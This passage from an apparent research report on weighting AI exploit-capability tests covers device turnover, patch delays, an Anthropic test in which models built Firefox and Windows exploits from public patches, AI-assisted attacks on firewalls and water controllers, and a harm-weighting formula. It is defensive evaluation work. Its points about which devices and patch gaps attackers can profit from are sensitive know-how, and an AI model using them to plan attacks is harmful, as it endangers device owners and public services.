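*p* = *a*(1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)).

The table shows the result if half of all new units are protected. A life of four years might suit a phone, 15 years a long-lived household or office device, and 25 years an industrial controller.

| Years since protected units went on sale | Life of 4 years | Life of 15 years | Life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 36% | 14% | 9% |
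| 10 | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 37% | 28% |

The protected share of devices in use can never exceed *a*, the protected share of new devices. If half of new devices remain unprotected, at least half of the devices in use will too. The protected share gets halfway to its limit in just under three years if the device life is four years, and in more than 17 years if it is 25.

The model gives a rough ceiling of about 27% for the share of iPhones in use that have memory tagging. It assumes that the average phone lasts four years and that every iPhone sold since the iPhone 17 went on sale in September 2025, about 15 months ago, has memory tagging. The real share is probably lower, because Apple also kept selling older iPhone models.

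The model has three main assumptions, and each can fail.

It assumes that the number of devices stays constant. In a growing market, a larger part of the stock is new, so the protected share rises faster. If the number of devices with a 15-year life grows by 5% a year, 22% are protected after five years instead of 14%. But there are also 28% more devices, so the number of unprotected ones is almost the same as at the start, even though their share has fallen.

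It also assumes that *a* reaches its final value immediately and stays there. If *a* instead rises steadily from zero to 50% over the five years, the protected share reaches 21% for devices with a four-year life and 7% for those with a 15-year life. The firmware surveys suggest that growth will be slow or uneven, and in some products *a* has fallen.

Finally, the model assumes that owners retire devices at random, so a new unit is as likely to be retired as an old one. If every unit instead lasted exactly *L* years, the protected share after five years would be 17% for a 15-year life, close to the original 14%. For a four-year life it would be the full 50%, because owners would have replaced every old unit. The assumption therefore matters more for phones than for controllers.

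Software updates can also change the share without devices being replaced, as the Pixel 11 update did. An analyst should add such changes separately for phones, but they have been too rare to matter much for most Linux devices.

The model starts when protected units go on sale, which can be years after the protection becomes available. In the firmware that Yu and colleagues examined, vendors used versions of the build tool Buildroot that were five years old on average. Suppose a developer of such a tool switches on a new protection today, it reaches half of new devices after five years, and the devices last 15 years. Ten years from now, only 14% of the devices in use would have the protection.

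## How long systems stay unpatched

A device tends to keep the mitigations it shipped with, but it becomes easier to attack whenever its owner does not install a new fix. A browser that lacks last week's fix still has its sandbox and address randomization, but an attacker can now use the fix to find the flaw. A weighting therefore needs data on patch delay as well as mitigations.

Working out an exploit from a patch used to require scarce experts, which gave owners some time. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

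### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how much AI models shorten this time. They used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel.

For Firefox, each model had a shell and a text editor but no internet access. It received the public source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and one build of the engine from before the fix and one from after. The team removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for each fix, because it can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Each model made three attempts per flaw.

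The first task was to trigger the flaw. A grader ran the model's input on both builds and counted a success only if the older build crashed and the newer one didn't. The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file outside the JavaScript sandbox, again only on the older build.

Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and built working exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws and exploited two. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the remaining models exploited none. The public models ran with Anthropic's safeguards off. These times come from the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, so a typical attempt would take longer.

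Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the team gave three models 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of them in all 50, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one.

The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The model received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public advisory. It then attacked a live Windows Server 2025 machine from a low-privilege account. All 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended.

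Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the flaws, which took up to six hours and cost about $2,200. It gained full control of the system with eight, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 crashed the machine with 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each, but none of the three gained full control. As in CyberBinGym, a test that counted only crashes would not have shown most of the difference between Mythos Preview and the other models.

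The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploit-likelihood ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one that had the lowest rating.

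Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because they already had a test setup from earlier work with Mozilla, and partly because it updates so quickly. Success against Firefox suggests that attackers would have enough time against products that update more slowly, but it does not show that a model has the skill to attack them. Even if the owner of an old router takes years to patch it, a model may fail because it cannot get the firmware running, as happened to most models in ReproBench.

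### Exploit time compared with patch time

A patch gap is the time the maker takes to turn a public fix into a release, plus the time each owner then takes to install it.

Firefox's 19-day median covers only the first part of the time systems stay unpatched. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the patched version of Firefox came out. During those 18 days, even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

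For Windows, the second part matters more, because Microsoft posts the patched files on the day it releases the update. Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates across an organization's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these devices received the update. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they don't include the share of devices offered the patch on the first day.

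Phones can wait much longer for fixes. *Aftershock* started from 152 public Linux fixes that seemed relevant to Android. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, built working exploits for 17 of the flaws. Each exploit took a median of 14.3 hours and cost a median of $321, or $1,692 per exploit counting screening and failed attempts. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10.

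Even 181 days is probably too low. The figure covers only the eight flaw-and-phone combinations that Google fixed during the study, so it leaves out those still waiting for a fix. It also excludes the time owners take to install the update. In the study, 64.1% of firmware images contained at least one already public flaw on the day Google released them. A phone can therefore have every available update and still lack a fix that is already public, so testers should not assume that a fully updated phone has no known flaws.

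### Measured delays for servers and network equipment

The largest set of patch records comes from the security company Qualys, which analysed them with Verizon. There are more than one billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. The flaws are all in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share still unpatched at several points after CISA listed the flaw.

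| Days after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The figure for the first week has barely changed in four years. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests that it may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that organizations do not exceed regardless of effort. The figures for later periods improved until 2024 and then got worse. Qualys attributes this decline to the workload, which grew from 296 million records to 527 million in a year. For flaws that organizations did fix, the median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days, but this excludes the 47 million records still open.

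Day 0 on this curve is the day CISA listed the flaw, which can be long after the fix came out. The data come from organizations that pay for vulnerability scanning, so they leave out home routers and probably most small businesses. The results also depend on which flaws are counted. In another part of the same report, which covers only critical flaws, the share still open after 90 days in 2025 is 11.9% rather than about 21%. Qualys sells tools for faster patching, which gives it a reason to emphasise delay.

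Verizon's most quoted figure is the median time an organization takes to patch a listed flaw on all its machines, which rose from 32 days to 43. This is compatible with a median of nine days per machine, because an organization finishes only when it patches the last machine. Organizations fully patched 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% the year before.

Averages across all machines hide large differences between products. For 52 prominent flaws, Qualys compared how long organizations took to patch different kinds of system. The median for laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days. It was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, 231 for one in F5 network equipment and 232 for one in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs routers and switches. These last three figures each describe a single flaw, and another F5 flaw had a median of 82 days, so none of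 them is a precise rate for a vendor. Qualys attributes the slower patching to manual updates, limits on downtime and fixed times for making changes.

Many flaws in network equipment also stay unpatched for more than a year. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2025 report, organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, during the year.

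There appears to be no published measurement of patch delay for industrial controllers from 2025 or 2026. A tester who wants to weight the roughly 134,000 industrial hosts that Censys (2026) found online therefore has to assume a range. It could run from about 230 days, the delay for the slower network equipment, to devices that never receive a patch.

Repeated internet scans could fill this gap, but they can make patching look faster than it is. For a year, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. The share running a version that predated one security fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. The paper also tracked individual addresses for five fixes, and at most 2.9% of the outdated ones had upgraded by the end. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and many new servers started out with newer versions, which also lowers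 the outdated share. Some of the missing servers may have upgraded and moved to a new address, so 2.9% could be too low. To measure patching, a tester needs to follow individual devices rather than the overall share.

### From a patch curve to an exposure sum

A patch curve gives the share of systems still unpatched on each day. To use it in a weighting, a tester can add up the number of unpatched systems on every day after a working exploit exists. If *N* systems have the flaw, *S*(*t*) is the share still unpatched *t* days after the fix becomes public, *T* is the day the exploit is ready and *H* is the last day of the period, then

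exposure = *N* × [*S*(*T*) + *S*(*T* + 1) + … + *S*(*H*)].

The unit is the system-day, meaning one system exposed for one day. 400 machines that stay vulnerable for 100 days contribute 40,000 system-days, compared with 400 if their owner patches them all after one day. Qualys uses a similar measure called Risk Mass.

Suppose two products have 1,000 systems each. Owners of the fast-patched product patch half of the remaining unpatched systems every seven days, and owners of the slow-patched product patch half every 180 days. A third product never gets a patch, and its owners keep every unit. The table gives the exposure in system-days over one year, first with an exploit that takes 30 days to build and then with one that takes one day.

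| Product | Exploit ready on day 30 | Exploit ready on day 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 540 | 9,600 | 9,100 |
| Slow | 168,200 | 195,600 | 27,400 |
| Never patched | 336,000 | 365,000 | 29,000 |

The faster exploit multiplies the fast product's exposure by about 18 but raises the slow product's by only 16%. In system-days, though, the slow product's increase is three times as large, because nearly all of its systems are still unpatched during the extra 29 days. The owner of a fast product loses most of the benefit of patching quickly, but the slow product still accounts for 95% of the two products' combined exposure.

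AI therefore makes patch delay matter less than it did, though it still matters a great deal. A tester who assumes that exploits take a month would give the fast product almost no weight. If exploits are ready in a day, the fast product would get about 5% of the weight in a comparison with the slow product, before adjusting for how well a model does on each.

The same method works on the Qualys curve for 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws by day 0, so every unpatched day counts as exposure. Drawing straight lines between the published points gives about 70 days of exposure per machine over the year. About half of that comes after day 91, even though only a fifth of the machines were still unpatched by then.

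CISA has responded to faster exploits with shorter deadlines. Its June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, gives federal agencies between three and 60 days to fix many flaws. Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk* explains that the deadline depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. If agencies met a three-day deadline every time, each affected system would be exposed for about three days instead of 70. That would still leave time for an attack, since Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in under an hour.

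The sum counts every unpatched system, including any that attackers can't reach, so the tester has to multiply it by the share they can reach. It also counts a system with two missing patches twice, although an attacker may need only one flaw. For a product with many open flaws, the number of systems with at least one of them is a better input.

The sum also starts too late when attackers have a zero-day. Attackers were using Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool, 30 days before it became public. Qualys estimates that those 30 days made up 36% of the average organization's exposure, and faster patching would not have shortened that period.

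### Products that never get another patch

When a maker stops supporting a product, every device stays unpatched against any new flaw until its owner replaces or disconnects it. If the average remaining life is 15 years, one flaw in 1,000 such devices leads to about 5.5 million system-days of exposure. Building the exploit 29 days sooner adds only about half a percent to that total.

For these products, the cost of an exploit may therefore matter more than the time it takes. An expert might not spend weeks on a flaw in a rare old router, and without an exploit the exposure is zero. At a few thousand dollars or less per exploit, more of these flaws could be worth an attacker's effort. But the evidence for those prices comes from flaws with a public fix, and an unsupported device gets no fix to compare with the flawed code. The maker may sometimes reveal the flaw by fixing the same code in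 a newer model.

The US government began to address part of this problem on February 5, 2026, with another CISA directive, BOD 26-02. It covers edge devices such as routers, firewalls and load balancers, which sit at the boundary of a network and are accessible from outside. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or supplies security updates.

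The directive binds federal civilian agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable:

- Immediately, agencies must update devices that can run a supported version. SANS, a security training organization, notes an exception where this would harm a mission-critical function.
- Within three months, they must make an inventory of devices on CISA's list of unsupported products and report it to CISA.
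- Within one year, they must remove devices that were already past the end of support.
- Within 18 months, they must remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified.
- Within two years, they must have a continuous process for finding devices that are about to lose support.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, the directive also applies to some equipment that agencies do not run themselves, under contracts for managed network hardware and for services that a contractor hosts on an agency's behalf.

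The inventory is the most useful part for weighting exploit tests. It was due on May 5, 2026, and should include devices that an outside scan would miss or fail to identify. But it leaves out private companies, local water utilities and controllers deep inside a network, and agencies may overlook some of their own equipment. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that CISA's list is not public, so testers outside the government can't see which products count. If CISA published totals for each type of device, without naming agencies or locations, testers could use a measured number of unsupported devices for at least one group of owners.

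## What attackers exploit in practice, and what AI adds

A count of reachable, unpatched systems shows how many machines attackers could target, but not how many they try to enter or whether they need an exploit to get in. There appears to be no public figure for the share of the installed base that attackers try to enter, but records of real attacks give some idea of their choices. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, and in two well-documented campaigns of 2026 they seem to have needed no exploit at the start.

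### Records of real attacks

Several organizations besides CISA keep catalogues of exploited flaws, and their totals vary widely. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 and lists 82 for CISA's catalogue, which the Qualys patching figures are based on.

The totals depend partly on which products security organizations monitor. VulnCheck's first reports of exploitation came from 79 organizations. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress, a type of website software, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. By contrast, attackers could use a flaw in an obscure router for years without anyone adding it to a catalogue. A catalogue entry also shows only that attackers have used a flaw at least once, not how often or against how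 many systems.

Sensor networks come closer to measuring how often attackers exploit a flaw. They are decoys or deliberately vulnerable machines that log every attempt against them, including attempts to use very old flaws. VulnCheck's sensors, which are real vulnerable hosts, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. On Forescout's industrial decoys, EtherNet/IP accounts for 22% of all interactions, the second-highest share of any industrial protocol. Sensors mostly attract attackers who scan widely, so they miss attackers who go straight to a chosen victim.

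Annual breach reports examine successful break-ins. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making exploitation more common than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. AI is probably not the main reason for the increase. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the strongest current models were released, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute more of the increase to patching backlogs. Breach reports cover organizations that noticed and investigated an intrusion, and few owners of hijacked home routers do so.

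The best-known model for predicting attacks, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates daily how likely attackers are to try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. It learns from records of past attacks, so gaps in those records affect its predictions. Its predictions could also lag behind changes in what attackers find worthwhile, for example if AI makes a difficult exploit easy to develop.

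### The age and type of exploited flaws

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. VulnCheck measures how long each flaw had been public when that evidence appeared.

| Time from publication to first evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
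| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 209 (24%) | 93 (19%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median fell from 120 days to 80. About 70% of the flaws in the 2026 column had been public for a year or less, but the table doesn't measure how often attackers reuse old flaws. It counts each flaw only once, when the first evidence appears, so a router attack in 2026 that uses a flaw attackers have known since 2019 isn't counted. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, names old components such as ColdFusion and Log4j in its account of the infrastructure that attackers targeted most in 2025.

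Newly published flaws can also affect old devices. A flaw published this spring may have been in a router since its owner bought it ten years ago.

Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for 163 of the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, more than any other product group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* lists the next three groups as network edge devices (68), operating systems (44) and server software (40). The makers of the affected edge devices include suppliers to large organizations, such as Cisco and Palo Alto, and consumer brands, such as D-Link, Netgear and TOTOLINK.

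Most of the content management flaws are in WordPress plugins. The plugins use PHP, a memory-safe language, so stack canaries are mostly irrelevant to these flaws. A tester who groups targets only by memory protections could not properly classify the largest category of exploited flaws.

Many exploited flaws require no action by a user, so they suit attacks on unattended equipment such as routers and controllers, which have no user to open a malicious file. In the second quarter of 2026, these made up 62% of the exploited flaws that the security company Rapid7 tracked, up from 53% a year earlier.

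Industrial control systems are not among VulnCheck's ten largest categories, and Forescout knows of only one flaw in Rockwell controllers that attackers have exploited. The flaw dates from 2021, and CISA added it to its catalogue in March 2026. A tester who took weights directly from a catalogue would give industrial controllers almost no weight. This would be a mistake if attackers can enter the controllers without exploiting a flaw, because the catalogue doesn't record such attacks.

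### Why attackers reuse exploits

VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited flaws for every 100 new flaws published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Attackers can ignore nearly all flaws because one working exploit is often enough to reach many systems.

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) tested this idea on records of attacks against more than a million real systems. The great majority of attacks on each software version exploited a single flaw. Attackers used an exploit for two years before replacing it. How often new exploits appeared depended on how quickly the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known about a flaw.

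Developing an exploit takes effort, so attackers have little reason to build a new one while an old one still works on most systems. Suppose 10,000 systems run the same product and an existing exploit works on 9,000 of them. A new exploit that works on all 10,000 gives the attacker only 1,000 more systems. Once owners have patched most of the 9,000 against the old exploit, the new one becomes worth the effort.

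In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) turned this into a model of how an attacker plans over time. If each exploit has a large fixed cost, the model predicts that mass attackers will use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on about two million attack signatures supported all three predictions.

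These findings affect how a tester should treat a device with many open flaws. In an analysis of millions of devices, Forescout (2026) found an average of nearly 32 flaws on each router or switch. If attackers had an independent 1% chance of exploiting each of those flaws in the next month, the chance that they would exploit at least one would be a little over a quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because attackers who can already exploit a device have little reason to develop a second exploit for it.

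By the same reasoning, new exploits should be rare for a legacy product that nobody updates, even one full of flaws, because the old exploits keep working. However, both studies predate AI models that can write exploits, and their explanation depends on a fixed cost that these models may reduce.

### The FortiGate campaign

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker with limited skills got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker scanned the internet for the firewalls' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the owner had left the page open to the internet and required only a password to log in. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

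Amazon's investigators know an unusual amount about the campaign because the attacker left attack plans, victims' data and code on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write most of the tools, draw up plans with expected success rates and time estimates, and suggest next steps. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems.

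Inside several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials and targeted the backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack. Attempts to exploit flaws mostly failed. The attacker's notes mention flaws numbered from 2019 to 2024, but the victims had patched the services or closed the ports the exploits needed, or the flaw did not affect their version. The attacker usually moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

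A model better at writing exploits would have removed only some of these obstacles. The attacker would still have needed a zero-day against patched services. But AWS writes that the attacker could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed, and the strongest models of late 2026 might be able to do both.

The campaign also shows that data on mitigations and patches don't capture weaknesses in how systems are configured. The firewalls were vulnerable because they combined an open management page with a login that lacked a second check. A firewall with every patch and memory protection could have been among the 600.

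This is a single case, and Amazon could study it in such detail only because the attacker was careless. More skilled attackers probably hide their notes better, so published cases may make AI-assisted attackers look less capable than they are.

### The attacks on US water utilities

On July 28, 2026, Minnesota's state IT agency reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems. Two days later, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. By early August, news organizations put the number of states at 12, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026).

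The attackers connected to Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases could not control it. At least one organization also found changes to the instructions its controllers run. Utilities reported flooding and lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. Tenable reports that a pressure drop in Georgia led one authority to advise its 300,000 customers to boil their water.

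Forescout looked for exposed Rockwell controllers in the affected cities and found 22, a tiny part of the disputed national total. Firmware versions suggest that 19 of them had a memory error from 2017. Sources disagree about how serious the error is. Forescout lists it as a way to take the controller out of service, while CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* describes it as a way for attackers to run their own code. Attackers can use the error only if the Modbus protocol is switched on, which Forescout could not confirm.

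Whichever description is right, Forescout judged that the attackers could have caused the reported effects without exploiting this flaw or any other. Depending on its settings, a controller may accept configuration changes over EtherNet/IP without a login from anyone who can connect to it. An attacker doesn't need a memory exploit to change settings on such a controller.

Forescout could not confirm that the attackers had touched any of the 22 controllers, or that all 22 belonged to water utilities. The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) notes that neither the government alerts nor Forescout explain how the attackers chose their targets or first got in. A Forescout manager told CyberScoop that the speed and scale of the attacks pointed to mass scanning rather than a zero-day. Neither the two agencies nor Forescout reported any use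 of AI.

### What officials reported in autumn 2026

By autumn, government agencies were describing AI-assisted attacks as common. On November 13, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program built for testing an organization's own defences, in which AI agents carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. According to the text of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and in some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

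On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, more thorough, more persistent and cheaper to run. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, either of which AI agents can find in minutes.

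The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, describes similar methods, including mapping an organization's websites, probing its programming interfaces and login systems, and trying passwords across many accounts. The FBI writes that the attacks quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and an executive order requires the term, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

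Neither agency's account centres on newly written exploits for memory errors. This may be partly because an attacker who used a new exploit quietly would be less likely to appear in either account. The NCSC describes current AI attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has no planted flaw. Unlike the November statement about what attackers have done, this one concerns what models can do in a test.

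### The objection that AI adds little

These cases support a serious objection to giving legacy systems a large weight. If attackers can already enter a system with a guessed password, a missing login or a public exploit, a model that writes a new exploit adds almost nothing. A test weighted towards such systems would give the model a high score and make it look dangerous, even though attackers would do just as well without it. On this view, hardened targets deserve more weight than their share of systems in use, because attackers are more likely to need a new exploit to enter them.

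Flashpoint collected 21,667 newly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 and found that about 4,100 (19%) already had public or working exploit code. It recorded attacks on only 239 flaws in that period. Some of the code is probably unreliable or only crashes the target, but most flaws seem to go unattacked for reasons other than a lack of exploits.

VulnCheck also checked whether AI has affected which flaws attackers choose. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. VulnCheck concludes that AI's impact so far has been "real but modest".

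This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1,061 flaws came mostly from people who report flaws so that makers can fix them, and attackers do not label the flaws they find with AI. The comparison also leaves out exploits that attackers wrote with AI for flaws found by humans, although exploit tests measure the ability to write such exploits. Many of the flaws had been public for only a few months by the end of June, while the median time to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days.

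### Lower costs and more attackers

AI can increase the harm without changing the attacker's success rate, which the objection treats as the thing that matters. Suppose an attacker working by hand tries 100 exposed devices a month and gets into 80. With AI agents, the same attacker tries 1,000 and gets into 800. The success rate is 80% both times, but the attacker gets into 720 more devices a month. Measures of what AI adds should therefore include the number of systems entered for a given amount of time or money, as well as the success rate on each system.

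AI may also enable attacks by people who could not otherwise have carried them out. AWS believes that the FortiGate campaign would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The FBI said in a November alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. It added that researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed online by early November. The program also has legitimate uses, so not every console belongs to a criminal. The count also leaves out consoles behind firewalls, which the researchers could not see.

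This is good evidence that AI adds to the danger for poorly protected systems, but much weaker evidence for weighting *exploit* tests towards them, because the attackers mostly used AI to scan, plan and try passwords. A model could do all of that well and still fail at ExploitGym. To measure this kind of harm, testers need tasks that let a model enter a legacy device by any route, and a comparison group of people who have only ordinary tools.

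### Rare devices and neglected flaws

Exploit-writing skill matters more when attackers have no easier way into a device. Suppose the owners of all exposed MicroLogix controllers set strong passwords, so that an attacker needs an exploit, and that each controller is worth $5 to a criminal. An exploit that costs $20,000 of expert time would then break even only if it worked on at least 4,000 devices. Forescout found 2,224 MicroLogix 1400 controllers and 349 of the 1100 model online, so an exploit for either model would lose money.

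If AI cut the cost to $2,000, roughly what Claude Mythos Preview's successful Windows exploits cost, the break-even point would fall to 400 devices. The 1400 would become a worthwhile target, and the 1100 would fall just short. The prices for controllers are invented, and poor results on ReproBench suggest AI might struggle with unfamiliar firmware. But under the work-averse model, cheaper exploits would still make less common devices worth attacking. An attacker who wants to disrupt a water supply, rather than make money, might have accepted the higher price anyway.

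The same change could affect old flaws that nobody had bothered to exploit. Forescout lists about ten known flaws in the two MicroLogix models, and attackers are not known to have used any of them. NCSC head Richard Horne warned on November 3 that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. Experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation by then, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

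If AI were leading attackers to exploit neglected flaws, more flaws should have their first recorded attack long after publication. VulnCheck's data show no such increase through June 2026. In the first half of the year, 148 flaws had been public for over a year when the first evidence of an attack appeared, compared with 320 in all of 2025, which is slightly fewer per month. These figures end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates to September.

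## Calculating the weights

To estimate harm, a tester has to combine the number of systems attackers can reach, how often attackers target them, how much damage a successful attack does, and how much a model improves the attackers' odds. A short formula can combine these into a weight for each target class, then use the weights to calculate the model's overall score and the harm the model adds.

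### The formula

The tester divides reachable systems into target classes, such as unpatched routers without mitigations, and estimates five numbers for each class:

- *N*, the number of reachable systems
- *e*, the relative chance that attackers try any one of them in a given period
- *c*, the average harm when an attacker gets in
- *p*, the share of attempts that succeed with the AI model
- *b*, the share of attempts that succeed without it.

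The weight of a class is its share of the total of *N* × *e* × *c*:

weight = (*N* × *e* × *c* for the class) ÷ (sum of *N* × *e* × *c* over all classes).

The two results are then

score = sum over all classes of weight × *p*

added harm = sum over all classes of *N* × *e* × *c* × (*p* − *b*).

The score depends only on the relative sizes of *e* and of *c* across classes, because any factor common to all classes cancels out. Calculating added harm requires values in actual units, such as attempts per system per year and dollars per successful attack.

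Parts of this method are standard. Survey statisticians routinely divide a population into classes and average the results with fixed weights, and risk analysts multiply frequency, probability and harm, then subtract a baseline. Weighting an exploit test by *N* × *e* × *c* was devised for this problem, and no published exploit test appears to do it.

The table applies the formula to three classes with invented numbers. Here *e* is the number of attempts per system per year.

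| Class | *N* | *e* | *c* | Weight | *p* | *b* | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected routers | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | $500 | 10% | 40% | 35% | $0.5 million |
| Industrial controllers | 20,000 | 0.05 | $40,000 | 40% | 10% | 2% | $3.2 million |
| Patched servers | 5,000,000 | 0.01 | $1,000 | 50% | 2% | 1% | $0.5 million |

The model scores 9% and adds $4.2 million of harm a year. Controllers make up 0.3% of the systems but have 40% of the weight. Controllers and routers each contribute four of the nine points in the score, but controllers account for about three-quarters of the added harm. Routers account for only 12% of it, because attackers already succeed on 35% of them without the model. Reporting only the score would make the two look equally important.

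The formula for added harm assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. If attackers use the model to try twice as many routers, the added harm for that class is *N* × *c* × (attempts with AI × *p* − attempts without AI × *b*), or $4.5 million instead of $0.5 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this longer form and also allows the harm per success to change. The longer form is better whenever a tester has even a rough estimate of how many more attacks AI makes possible.

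The systems in a narrower class are more alike, but using narrower classes requires more tasks. Dividing four kinds of device by whether they have mitigations, whether their patches are current, and whether the bug is a memory error or a logic flaw already makes 32 classes. At 20 tasks per class, a test would need 640 tasks, many of them on firmware that is hard to run. Testers can save work by merging classes that have similar values of *e*, *c*, *p* and *b*.

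### Why counts alone mislead

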